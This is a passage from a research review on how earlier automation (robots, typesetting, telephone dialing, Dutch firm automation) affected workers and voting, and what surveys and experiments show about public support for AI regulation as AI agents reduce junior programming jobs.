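Factory workers already in their jobs became more likely to stay with the same employer. Many moved to new tasks there, in better-paid, less routine jobs. Workers who had to leave their plants lost substantial earnings. Young people were hurt most, because factories hired fewer of them and they started in services instead. An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots*, attributed the whole decline in manufacturing jobs to this drop in hiring.

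This pattern resembles what Raymond and Dillon found after firms adopted Copilot. German employers may have kept their staff partly because dismissing people was expensive. Dauth and colleagues found that job losses in manufacturing were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. American software companies can dismiss people more easily, so their current staff may be less secure if agents take over the work of more experienced employees.

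Where robots were more common, young Germans also moved away from vocational training and toward university. Vocational training was Germany's main route to a career without a degree, and in 1994 nearly four in five of the workers in the data had completed it. Dauth and colleagues think the change may leave young people better off in the long run, since graduates tend to get better jobs. Those who would have done well in a factory apprenticeship but could not get into university are less likely to benefit. German students pay little or no tuition, so the same change would cost an American more.

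### Automation at Dutch firms

Existing workers bore more of the harm from automation in the Netherlands. Firms there tend to spend little on automation for years and then a lot at once. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) used these bursts of spending to identify when each firm automated, and tracked what happened to its workers. An earlier version of the study covered 36,490 companies and around 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Trickle-Down Disaster of Automation*.

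After automation, workers were more likely to leave their employers. Over five years, the average worker lost income equal to 9% of a year's earnings, or about a month's pay, mostly by working fewer days. Some may have lost far more. If nine workers in ten had lost nothing, the tenth would have lost almost eleven months' pay. Losses were larger in smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that benefits made up for only part of the loss, but that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs did.

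The Dutch and German results are more compatible than they seem. The Dutch study followed people who already had jobs at the firms, so it couldn't measure losses among people those firms never hired. Job growth slowed at Dutch firms when they automated, which suggests newcomers may have lost out too. The studies also cover different technologies, since the Dutch one counts spending on many kinds of automation, not only robots.

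Dutch workers suffered no such losses when their firms invested in computers. This is only mildly reassuring for programmers, because coding agents take over whole tasks, and the computers in the study probably did that less often than they helped people with their work.

### Comparing the cases

The table includes the New York and London printers. Its times are not directly comparable, because some cover the spread of a technology and others cover the period researchers studied.

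| Case | Who bore the loss | New entry jobs | Time | Conditions that also hold for programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typesetting, New York | Mostly would-be apprentices; printers kept their pay but lost status | Mostly clerical, with little chance of promotion | Decades, as printers retired | Employers can cut hiring without dismissing staff |
| Typesetting, London | Existing workers, and anyone who would have followed them | No good evidence | About a year | Employers can keep producing during a strike |
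| Drafting | Unclear, but beginners lost the work they learned from | Drafting itself stayed open without a bachelor's degree | About 40 years | Machines take the routine work first |
| Telephone operating | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | Yes, in offices and restaurants | Minutes in a small city, almost 60 years nationally | The remaining work requires more experience |
| German robots | Mostly young entrants | Yes, in services | 20 years studied | Firms keep their staff and hire fewer young people |
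| Dutch automation | Existing workers, especially older ones | Not measured | Losses measured over five years | Each firm decides when to automate |

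## Studies of voting after earlier automation

No one knows how the displaced printers and telephone operators voted. Researchers have better evidence on industrial robots, which spread when surveys already covered both people's jobs and their votes. In most studies, exposure to robots moved people toward the radical right (nationalist parties that oppose immigration and the political establishment) or kept them from voting. The effects are small, and the studies mostly concern people who already had careers, so someone who never gets a first programming job may react differently.

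### Robots and the 2016 election

In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested whether robots had changed those results. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, as Dauth and colleagues did for Germany. For example, if carmakers installed ten more robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, exposure rose by one robot per thousand workers (0.10 × 10) in a city where 10% of workers made cars.

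Frey and colleagues made this calculation for 722 local labor markets. They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The table shows how much the share rose for each additional robot per thousand workers.

| Method | Rise in Republican share (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison of counties | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
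| Counties in the same state, with controls | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Same, predicting exposure from 1980 jobs | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| Same, predicting exposure from 1980 jobs and European robots | 6.8 | −4.9 to 18.4 |

Trade, immigration and regional decline often affected the same places as robots, so they could all bias a study like this. The controls include competition from Chinese imports, jobs that firms could move abroad, the share of residents born abroad, education and the size of the manufacturing sector. Adding the trade and offshoring measures hardly changed the estimate, so the robot effect wasn't simply the effect of Chinese competition. But comparing counties only within the same state cut the estimate by more than half, so region matters a great deal. Carmaking areas, which tend to have the most robots, may also have turned to Trump for reasons unrelated to robots.

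The last two rows address another problem, that a local slump could both anger voters and push firms to automate. A slump in 2012 can't have affected where industries were in 1980. European robot use predicted American exposure within states too weakly, which explains the very wide interval in the last row.

Frey and colleagues prefer the 1.3 estimate, which implies that robots accounted for about 1.1 points of the average county's 5.9-point swing to the Republicans. They calculate that if exposure had risen 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 points. With the 0.5 estimate, she would have won only Michigan of the three, and Trump would still have won the presidency.

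A party's share of a county's vote can also change without anyone switching parties, if turnout changes. *Robots, China and Polls* (Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to study turnout in the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by 0.64 percentage points. American employers added about 80,000 robots in each eight-year period, which the study estimates reduced the number of votes cast nationally by about 720,000. If turnout is 60%, a fall of 0.64 points removes about 11 of every 1,000 voters. In an evenly divided county where all 11 would have voted Democratic, the Republican share rises by half a point. This case is extreme, but it would produce the lowest estimate in the table without any new Trump voters.

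### Measuring exposure person by person

Surveys can link votes to individuals, but a person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to automation. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a delivery van would count as unexposed. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread.

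Their measure combines each person's chance of working in various occupations, how easily machines can do the work, and how fast the country was installing robots that year. For example, suppose men of a certain age, education and region used to have a 30% chance of factory work, which scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 70% chance of office or shop work, which scores 0.1. Each of these men scores 0.31 (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), whatever he does now. The researchers then multiply this score by the pace of robot adoption.

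In data from Western Europe, people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) reports an increase of 2.8 percentage points on a baseline of 4.8%, and a weaker effect on the radical left. That is a large relative increase, but the great majority of exposed people would still vote for other parties. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?* describes automation as a subsidiary economic cause of extremism in Europe.

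This method suits the question of blocked entry unusually well because it gives a high score to a 22-year-old who would once have become a welder, even if no factory ever hired him. However, the main estimate averages such people with displaced workers and workers who kept their jobs.

The drawback is that people with similar scores are alike in other ways. High scores go mostly to less educated men in industrial regions, and radical-right parties also appealed to these men on immigration. Anelli and colleagues found that the relationship held when they accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. Automation may have partly caused those attitudes, in which case controlling for them would hide some of its effect.

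### Losing status and losing income

People can react politically to automation without losing their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied routine workers, such as machine operators and office clerks, using surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Routine workers make up about 25–30% of the workforce in rich democracies, and many keep their jobs until they retire. Their occupations shrink mainly because more people leave and fewer enter.

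Kurer compared people who stayed in routine work with people who left it by different paths, giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people to make the groups comparable. Fear of slipping down the social order, rather than unemployment or hardship, drove support for right-wing populists. People who lost their jobs reacted with economic demands. In an early summary of the work, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine jobs.

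The New York printers were in the position Kurer describes, with secure wages but a skill that no longer mattered much. Programmers who keep their jobs could end up in the same position, and might be more drawn to the populist right than the applicants their employers no longer hire. But advertised pay for senior developers has risen by about a quarter since 2022, so few of them may feel that they are losing status.

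Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, assumed that people entering the labor market, who have no earlier job to compare with, get their idea of a good outcome largely from their parents. Using a long-running German household survey, they trained an algorithm to predict a person's occupational status from the father's job and education and from facts about the person's childhood, such as school grades at 15. They measured status by the typical education and pay in each occupation, and disappointment by the gap between predicted and actual status.

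They then looked at votes in the 2017 federal election among about 5,900 people. People whose status was 15.5 points (one standard deviation) below the prediction were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to abstain than similar people whose status matched it. They were also 1.8 points more likely to vote for a radical party of the left or right and 2.7 points less likely to vote for a mainstream one. About 14% of people voted for a radical party. These comparisons hold education, income and employment constant.

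The survey can't prove that disappointment caused the votes, since it compares different people at a single election. Poor health, for example, might both hold back a career and make someone dissatisfied with politics. The measure did match a more direct one for a small group of younger people, who had reported at 17 which jobs they hoped for. Studies of this kind also struggle to separate the effect of falling below one's parents from the effect of being near the bottom, because the fall is the difference between the parents' position and the child's. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* applies statistical models designed to separate the two effects to surveys from eleven Western European countries.

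Status seems to predict radical-right voting better than income does. The status account began with Gidron and Hall's *The Politics of Social Status*, which tried to explain why the populist right appealed to working-class men. Kurer and van Staalduinen found that disappointed expectations were more strongly related to radical-right voting than income was, though education was more strongly related than either. *Who Is Left Behind?* distinguishes having less money than before from having less relative to others, and identifies the latter as the main economic source of radical-right support.

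Chugunova and colleagues found that robots and Chinese imports reduced household income by similar amounts, about $570 and $760 a year respectively for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, but only robots reduced voter turnout. The size of the income loss alone would therefore not have been enough to predict how people responded.

If money isn't the main grievance, compensation may not remove it. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 rounds of an international survey and compared countries with different early retirement benefits, public services and employment rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left, and also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. Compensation made little difference, and where it did, exposed workers were even more likely to vote for each of them.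 But governments may have spent most where people were already angriest, which would make compensation look less effective than it was.

*Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of Gingrich's paper, attributes the split to material loss, which moves voters left, and lost status, which moves them to the populist right. On that reasoning, a paid apprenticeship that leads to a developer's job would do more to prevent discontent than a payment to people who couldn't get one.

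### Winners, and the first studies of AI

Automation also affects voting among the workers it benefits. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll linked British survey data to the growth of computing equipment and software in each industry from 1997 to 2017. Digitalization brought economic gains to people with middle and high levels of education. They became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and the party in government. If AI makes experienced developers better off, they may add to support for the status quo, while people shut out of the occupation may not vote.

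The first studies of AI exposure and voting disagree about the direction of the effect. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found that adoption raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections. They attribute this to stronger local economies and changes in the makeup of the electorate. Their measure is based on the job market for AI skills, so it probably picks out places that were doing well.

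*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that people in Western Europe whose occupations are exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its proposed explanation is that they expect AI to raise their pay more than it threatens their jobs. However, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which measures exposure by comparing patents with job tasks in 26 European countries, found more support for the radical right among exposed workers. Its surveys predate ChatGPT, so the result can hardly be a reaction to generative AI.

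In the United States, supporters of the two parties also do different work, which complicates these studies. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, report that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, and that Democrats held jobs that were more exposed to AI. A study that only compared exposed and unexposed workers would therefore find that exposed workers leaned Democratic, even if AI had changed nobody's mind.

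None of these exposure scores works well for beginners. A restaurant worker whom AI kept out of programming counts as barely exposed. Two newer projects examine employers' demand for workers more directly. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese 2025) combines British job vacancies with 29 rounds of an election survey to test whether threats to people's job prospects make them see society as less fair and push them toward challenger parties. *Political Implications of Firm-Level Exposure to Automation* (Kurer and Allardice) measures AI adoption in Switzerland from firms' recruitment, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did in the United States.

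### From a closed route to a vote

The loss of junior programming jobs can change an election only if people who expected to get those jobs fail to find anything comparable. They must also blame something that politicians can act on, find a party that offers an answer, and vote.

The expectation is uncertain for many people without degrees. By Kurer and van Staalduinen's measure, a cashier's son who tries to become a developer and ends up working in a shop isn't disappointed, because he has done about as well as his background predicted. He may feel otherwise, particularly if he paid $10,000 for a bootcamp. The measure better fits a lawyer's daughter who has a computing degree and no job. Kurer and van Staalduinen also think disappointment may fade as younger generations learn to expect less. For example, someone who starts high school today may never plan on a programming career.

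Young people shut out of an occupation by automation often find another job instead of forming a lasting grievance. They generally found other work after German factories adopted robots and American telephone companies replaced operators with dialing. The political effect probably depends on how good the other work is. Häusermann (2019) argues in *Dualization and electoral realignment* that people who are unemployed or in insecure work, most of them in services, mainly abstain, while manufacturing workers, who traditionally had secure jobs, drive support for the populist right. This suggests that a young person who ends up in insecure service work would be more likely to stop voting than to support the populist right.

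Whom people will blame is the least predictable part of the argument. In *The link between downward class mobility and far-right support*, Gugshvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas distinguish people who blame themselves for their decline from those who blame others. Rejected applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down. Even the junior developers interviewed in Brazil rarely blamed AI for the shortage of first jobs.

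Gallego and Kurer (2022) warn in their review of this research, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, that people may also blame the wrong thing. Politicians have encouraged some of the confusion. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted 29 tweets by Trump up to April 2020 that mentioned automation, robots or technology, and at least 528 that mentioned trade or tariffs. Yet in a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, which Frey and colleagues cite, 35% named replacement by technology as a reason they weren't working, compared with 32% who named jobs going overseas.

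Even people who blame technology may not expect the government to help. In an online experiment by Chugunova and colleagues, people read about layoffs caused by imports, new technology or a reorganization. Those who read about technology considered the layoffs more inevitable and the federal government less able to deal with them. They were also more likely to say that the problem got too little political attention, so a politician who blamed AI might find an audience. Voters also hear far more about AI today than they did about factory robots in 2016.

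Which party gains depends partly on which parties are available and partly on voters' education. Among Germans without degrees, people whose expectations had been disappointed were more likely to vote for the radical right. This link was much weaker among graduates. Disappointed graduates leaned, if anything, toward the radical left, as did disappointed people whose fathers had high-status jobs, though the estimates for the left are imprecise. Among women, disappointment had almost no relationship with radical voting, but this matters less for software than for most occupations because most developers are men.

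Most American developers have degrees, so if the German pattern held in the United States, most of the discontent over junior programming jobs would come from people inclined to move left. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that in a two-party system, downward mobility may help outsiders such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

Piero Stanig told PsyPost in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of unions led to the rightward reaction to robots. Software developers have never had strong unions, so no established organization would turn their anger into demands on employers.

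People angered by automation may not vote. In the American survey data that Chugunova and colleagues used, people one standard deviation more exposed to robots were 11% less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. An early version of the Western European study, by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, found that exposure made people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Young people are also less likely to vote. In the German results, a 25-year-old was about six percentage points more likely to abstain than an otherwise similar 45-year-old. That difference is roughly five times the effect of one standard deviation of disappointment.

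The German estimates also give a rough idea of scale. Suppose that over five years AI kept 50,000 people without degrees out of programming, about the number who might otherwise have entered through bootcamps, and that each ended up one standard deviation below expectations. About 900 more of them would vote for radical parties and 600 more would abstain, compared with about 150 million people who vote in US presidential elections.

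The nearly 11 million workers without degrees in highly exposed gateway jobs are a much larger group. If they all suffered the same disappointment, about 190,000 more would vote for radical candidates. That could matter in an election as close as 2016, when fewer than 78,000 votes in three states decided the result, but the estimate assumes that AI harms every one of these workers.

### Votes and rules for AI

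These studies measured party choice, turnout, and broad attitudes such as trust, satisfaction with democracy and support for redistribution. They didn't measure support for safety testing of AI models or for a regulator to enforce it. Votes are a poor measure of that support because a party offers many policies together, and the radical right in Europe campaigned mainly on immigration.

Frey and colleagues write that Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. His promise to bring back mining and factory jobs implied limits on automation, but they doubt that many voters noticed this. Pew found in 2017 that 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. This finding shows support for protecting jobs, but not what those people thought about controlling how companies build AI or whether they were the ones whose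 votes changed.

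## Surveys and experiments on support for AI regulation

Unlike votes, surveys can show directly what people want governments to do about AI. The answers depend on whether a question measures support for slowing AI development, protecting jobs, or setting safety rules for the most advanced systems. People can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A bookkeeper, for example, might support a tax on companies that replace workers but have no opinion on whether AI developers should test whether their models can help people make weapons.

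In recent polls, each of the three attitudes has had more supporters than opponents. To test whether fear for jobs contributes to this support, researchers have changed what some participants in an experiment read or do, then compared their policy views with those of the other participants.

### A politician's statement about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI and jobs change what people want. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. About two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only about a quarter knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

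A control group of about 3,300 people read no political statement, and 64% of them said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Everyone else read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. The table shows how answers differed from the control group's, in percentage points.

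| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

Warnings about jobs raised the share of people who wanted the government to intervene from 64% to about 71%. But "intervene" could mean many things, including subsidizing AI companies. When people chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favored more than readers of the optimistic one.

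People could also pick one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3%, or some 340 people, did. Just over half of those signed the balanced petition and 36% signed the pessimistic one. The researchers couldn't link these signatures to the statement each person had read, so the table shows only what people said they would do.

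Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had little to gain from raising the subject, because their messages moved people toward the middle. Optimists responded most to the warnings and pessimists to the promises. The researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views.

A real campaign might have a larger effect than one statement by an invented politician with no party, because it repeats its message for months and names an opponent. The survey also predates the agents that now do much of a junior developer's work, and AI has become more important to voters since then. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, reported in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, though it still ranked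 only 29th of 39.

### Earlier experiments on automation

Most experiments before 2025 found smaller effects or none. They generally described robots or workplace software, when AI could do much less and got far less news coverage.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, surveyed 2,977 Americans a few months before ChatGPT came out. Participants read a news article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, and others said machines would replace the workers. Learning that machines were the cause barely changed support for helping the workers, taxing and regulating companies, or restricting trade and immigration. The study was large enough to detect all but small effects.

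Every participant read about layoffs, and about three-quarters of those given no reason for them supported retraining and financial help for the workers. Attributing the layoffs to automation didn't add to the concern they had already caused.

Ladreit offers two explanations. People did not consider automation especially unfair, and reading about it made them slightly more forgiving of companies. The share who said firms are justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work at lower cost rose from about 36% to 40%. The article also made people more worried about American jobs, but not about their own.

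People can change their view of what is fair without changing what they want from government. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge a company that was introducing labor-saving technology. Some read only about lost jobs and wages, some read a vague account of costs and benefits, and others saw tables of specific numbers. The researchers varied the numbers at random to separate the effects of prices, jobs and pay.

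Price had the largest effect on whether people called the company's decision fair. They were much more likely to do so if its products became 20% to 50% cheaper. Job losses and pay cuts also affected their judgment, but pay rises did not. People wanted much the same policies whichever version they read, and retraining was the most popular. Cheaper software might therefore make the loss of junior programming jobs seem more acceptable if people notice the saving. Many may not notice, because the software they use is free or comes with something else they have bought.

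Fear of losing one's own job seems to have more effect than reading about someone else losing theirs. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh asked a representative sample of American workers how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to robots or AI. Those who were more afraid were more likely to favor higher taxes and government handouts, hold populist attitudes, and plan to join a union, retrain or change occupation. They also report that the fear itself influences policy preferences and plans at work. This could explain Ladreit's result, since the article about the food manufacturer didn't make readers feel personally threatened.

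*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes earlier studies by Zhang, who told people about the risk of automation in general or to their own jobs. The information corrected their beliefs about the risk but didn't change their policy preferences. In a 2022 experiment the paper also describes, a message about technological risk increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

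### Does knowing more about AI increase support for rules?

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested how support for regulation responds to information about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected the strongest reaction from people whose own kind of work was under threat. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI.

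*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI and considered it riskier were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no difference. These are only correlations, and people who already want rules may read more about the dangers. But would-be programmers usually know more about AI than the average person, so they might support regulation more strongly than the public.

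Using AI can have the opposite effect. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve a work e-mail, judge which of two arguments was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and asked the rest not to.

Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would become more afraid of losing their jobs, but they didn't. They came to see AI as more useful and less of a threat to humanity, and became less supportive of government limits on it. However, they also moved to the left and favored more generous social policies. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about others who might not. If so, concern about jobs could increase support for redistribution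 while reducing support for AI governance.

That result may not hold for someone watching an AI agent do a programmer's work. ChatGPT in 2023 helped people with tasks they still controlled, and everyone in that experiment already had an account. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and automation taxes, but not for conventional redistribution.

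### Fear and measured risk

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared workers' fears with what was happening to jobs. They surveyed about 25,100 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, or about 10.6% a year (1 − √0.80). In a 2024 New York Federal Reserve survey, workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13% a year. If both figures are right, AI accounts for most of the job losses that workers expect.

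Hartley and colleagues then looked at job advertisements and at how many people left work. Occupations more exposed to AI showed no statistically significant change in either, and the researchers conclude that workers' fears have not come true. But they studied workers of all ages, while in the payroll and Copilot studies the harm fell mainly on young people whom companies never hired. A 45-year-old developer may be overestimating the risk of dismissal, but a survey of workers misses anyone who is out of work, including 22-year-olds already harmed because they can't find a first programming job.

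People who used AI at work put their risk at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among these users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 points higher, even when comparing people of similar background in the same broad occupation. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, and the less fearful ones for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn about their risk by watching AI do a central part of their job. People who already feared for their jobs might also use AI more to keep up, which would produce the same pattern.

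These findings help explain why experiments that manipulate fear and studies that compare occupations can produce different results. An occupation's AI exposure describes its tasks, but people's political views are more likely to depend on how threatened they feel. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, average perceived risk was only five percentage points higher in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones (21% against 16%).

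### What the question offers

In two polls, most respondents said AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. Blue Rose Research found 57% for too fast, 26% for about right and 2% for too slow. Neither question mentioned a law, so the answers don't show how many people would support one to slow AI down.

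When Blue Rose asked Americans what the government's priority on jobs should be, 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. Another 20% chose incentives for those companies to keep innovating, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". That wording makes the second choice hard to defend. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, accuses Blue Rose in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of using leading questions to build Democratic campaign messages. Blue Rose also tested a video telling voters that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF nevertheless accepts that the public's anxiety is real.

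Other results in the same slides show how much the wording matters. 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% were optimistic about its future development. 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but 52% were concerned about losing a job at all. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job, so mentioning AI seems to have increased the worry.

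Answers about regulation are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 66% of British people wanted close regulation of AI companies to minimize unintended harm, even if it slowed innovation, while 13% wanted companies to develop AI as fast as possible. A Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of American voters the previous month instead weighed regulation against the risk that countries such as China would take the lead in AI. In that poll, 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk and 33% thought strict regulation was.

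Neither question covers only safety rules for advanced systems. "Unintended harm" could mean unemployment, biased hiring software or an AI system that escapes human control. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a February 2026 release from a group that promotes AI rules, reports that voters in closely contested districts and states want "guardrails", which is also vague. Blue Rose came closest to the concern behind safety rules when it asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans. Sixty-nine percent expected it to be mostly harmful and 17% mostly beneficial. This fear need not involve jobs, and the question didn't cover what governments should do about it.

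*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people wanted much the same kind of regulation for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. The similarity across uses suggests that many people have a general attitude to governing AI rather than a separate one for each use, but it doesn't show that concern about jobs created that attitude.

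People who feel threatened by technology may prefer different policies for helping workers than other people do. Retraining was the most popular response in Magistro and colleagues' survey and among the most popular in Ladreit's. But in the studies that Haslberger and colleagues reviewed, people at greater risk from technology were generally more likely to want compensation, such as unemployment benefits, and only a few studies found that they were more likely to want retraining. Retraining may appeal more to people who don't expect to need it. Someone who paid for a coding bootcamp and didn't get a job has particular reason to be wary of another course.

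Support also differs more by party for some policies than for others. In the Blue Rose poll, 67% of Kamala Harris's voters put help for displaced workers first, compared with 50% of Trump's. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw limited regulation as the bigger risk. A politician who combined safety rules with large payments to displaced workers might therefore lose some people who would support the rules alone.

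### Who gets the blame

Ladreit's experiment supports Gallego and Kurer's warning that people may blame the wrong thing. When the article gave no reason for the layoffs, participants who said they had previously lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. When it named automation as the cause, they were not. Telling people the real cause may therefore direct their anger away from trade and immigrants, but in this study it did not direct that anger at companies or increase support for new rules for technology.

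Trade also seems to be an easier political target than technology. Battiston and colleagues cite research finding that promises to protect workers win politicians less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring. Voters can blame foreign competitors and ask for tariffs, but many of the companies automating jobs are local employers or make products voters like.

King's College London told people that British advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by about a third since 2022, and asked what had contributed most. Only 10% of the public chose AI tools replacing junior employees, while 20% chose rising employment costs, 16% chose a weak economy, and 31% thought all the suggested causes had combined. University students were more likely to blame AI, at 19%, but even more of them blamed the economy.

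These answers are reasonable, since much of the hiring slump had other causes. They also weaken the link between a closed career route and support for AI governance. A rejected applicant who blames the economy is likely to want lower taxes on employers or more public spending, and may have no view on AI laws.

### Age and education

Most people in every age group expect AI to reduce jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected this, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps.

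The most useful comparison of different groups comes from King's College London, which surveyed 2,000 members of the British public in April 2026, with additional samples of about 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers. The table shows the percentage of each group who were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses and the percentage who supported each policy over its alternative.

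| Group | Worried about job losses | Regulate AI companies closely | Protect jobs, even if AI adoption slows | Tax firms that replace workers, to fund retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 69 | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| Ages 16–29 | 69 | 57 | 49 | 53 |
| University students | 68 | 63 | 50 | 55 |
| Workers | 69 | 65 | 52 | 53 |
| Employers | 63 | 66 | 48 | 49 |

Young people were as worried as the public overall, but nine percentage points less likely to want close regulation. They were also more likely to say that AI companies should develop the technology as fast as possible (22% versus 13%). This is evidence against a simple link between fear for jobs and support for AI governance. Young people may find AI more useful, or they may worry more about their own prospects than about technology companies.

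The public was less divided over regulating AI companies, which 66% supported, than over protecting jobs, which 53% supported. The published totals don't show how many people supported both. The share could be anywhere from 19% (66 + 53 − 100) to 53%.

Education was more clearly linked to worry about one's own job. Among British workers, 45% of those with higher education qualifications worried that AI would replace them, compared with 34% of those without. Those with higher education qualifications were also more likely to be excited about AI making their jobs easier or more interesting (41% to 28%). Both differences would make sense if AI does more of the work in graduate jobs. The published results don't break down support for regulation by education, so it is unclear whether non-graduates are less interested in governing AI.

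In the Blue Rose poll, white Americans with college degrees were slightly more optimistic than pessimistic about AI's development (46% to 44%), while those without were slightly more pessimistic (43% to 41%). This gap is much smaller than the political divide over many other issues. Age made a larger difference. Among people aged 18 to 34, 47% were optimistic and 36% pessimistic, compared with 41% and 44% among those over 65.

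Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), which checked people's voting records, found that voters supported AI regulation more than non-voters did. Young people without secure jobs are among the least likely to vote, so politicians may hear mostly from older people with established careers rather than those whom AI keeps out of work.

Many British people also seem to see changing careers as an answer to AI. In the King's College London survey, 54% said young people should prioritize vocational and technical careers such as plumbing or construction, and 19% preferred university and graduate careers. Young people favored vocational careers by a smaller margin, 43% to 34%. Good pay in these trades could prevent some of the discontent.

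### People shut out of programming

None of these surveys isolates people who tried to become programmers but couldn't get in. King's College London asked the public about programmers as an occupation, and 46% expected AI to replace them or reduce their number, more than for any other job listed. Hartley and colleagues found that people who use AI for programming are more fearful, but those people already have jobs.

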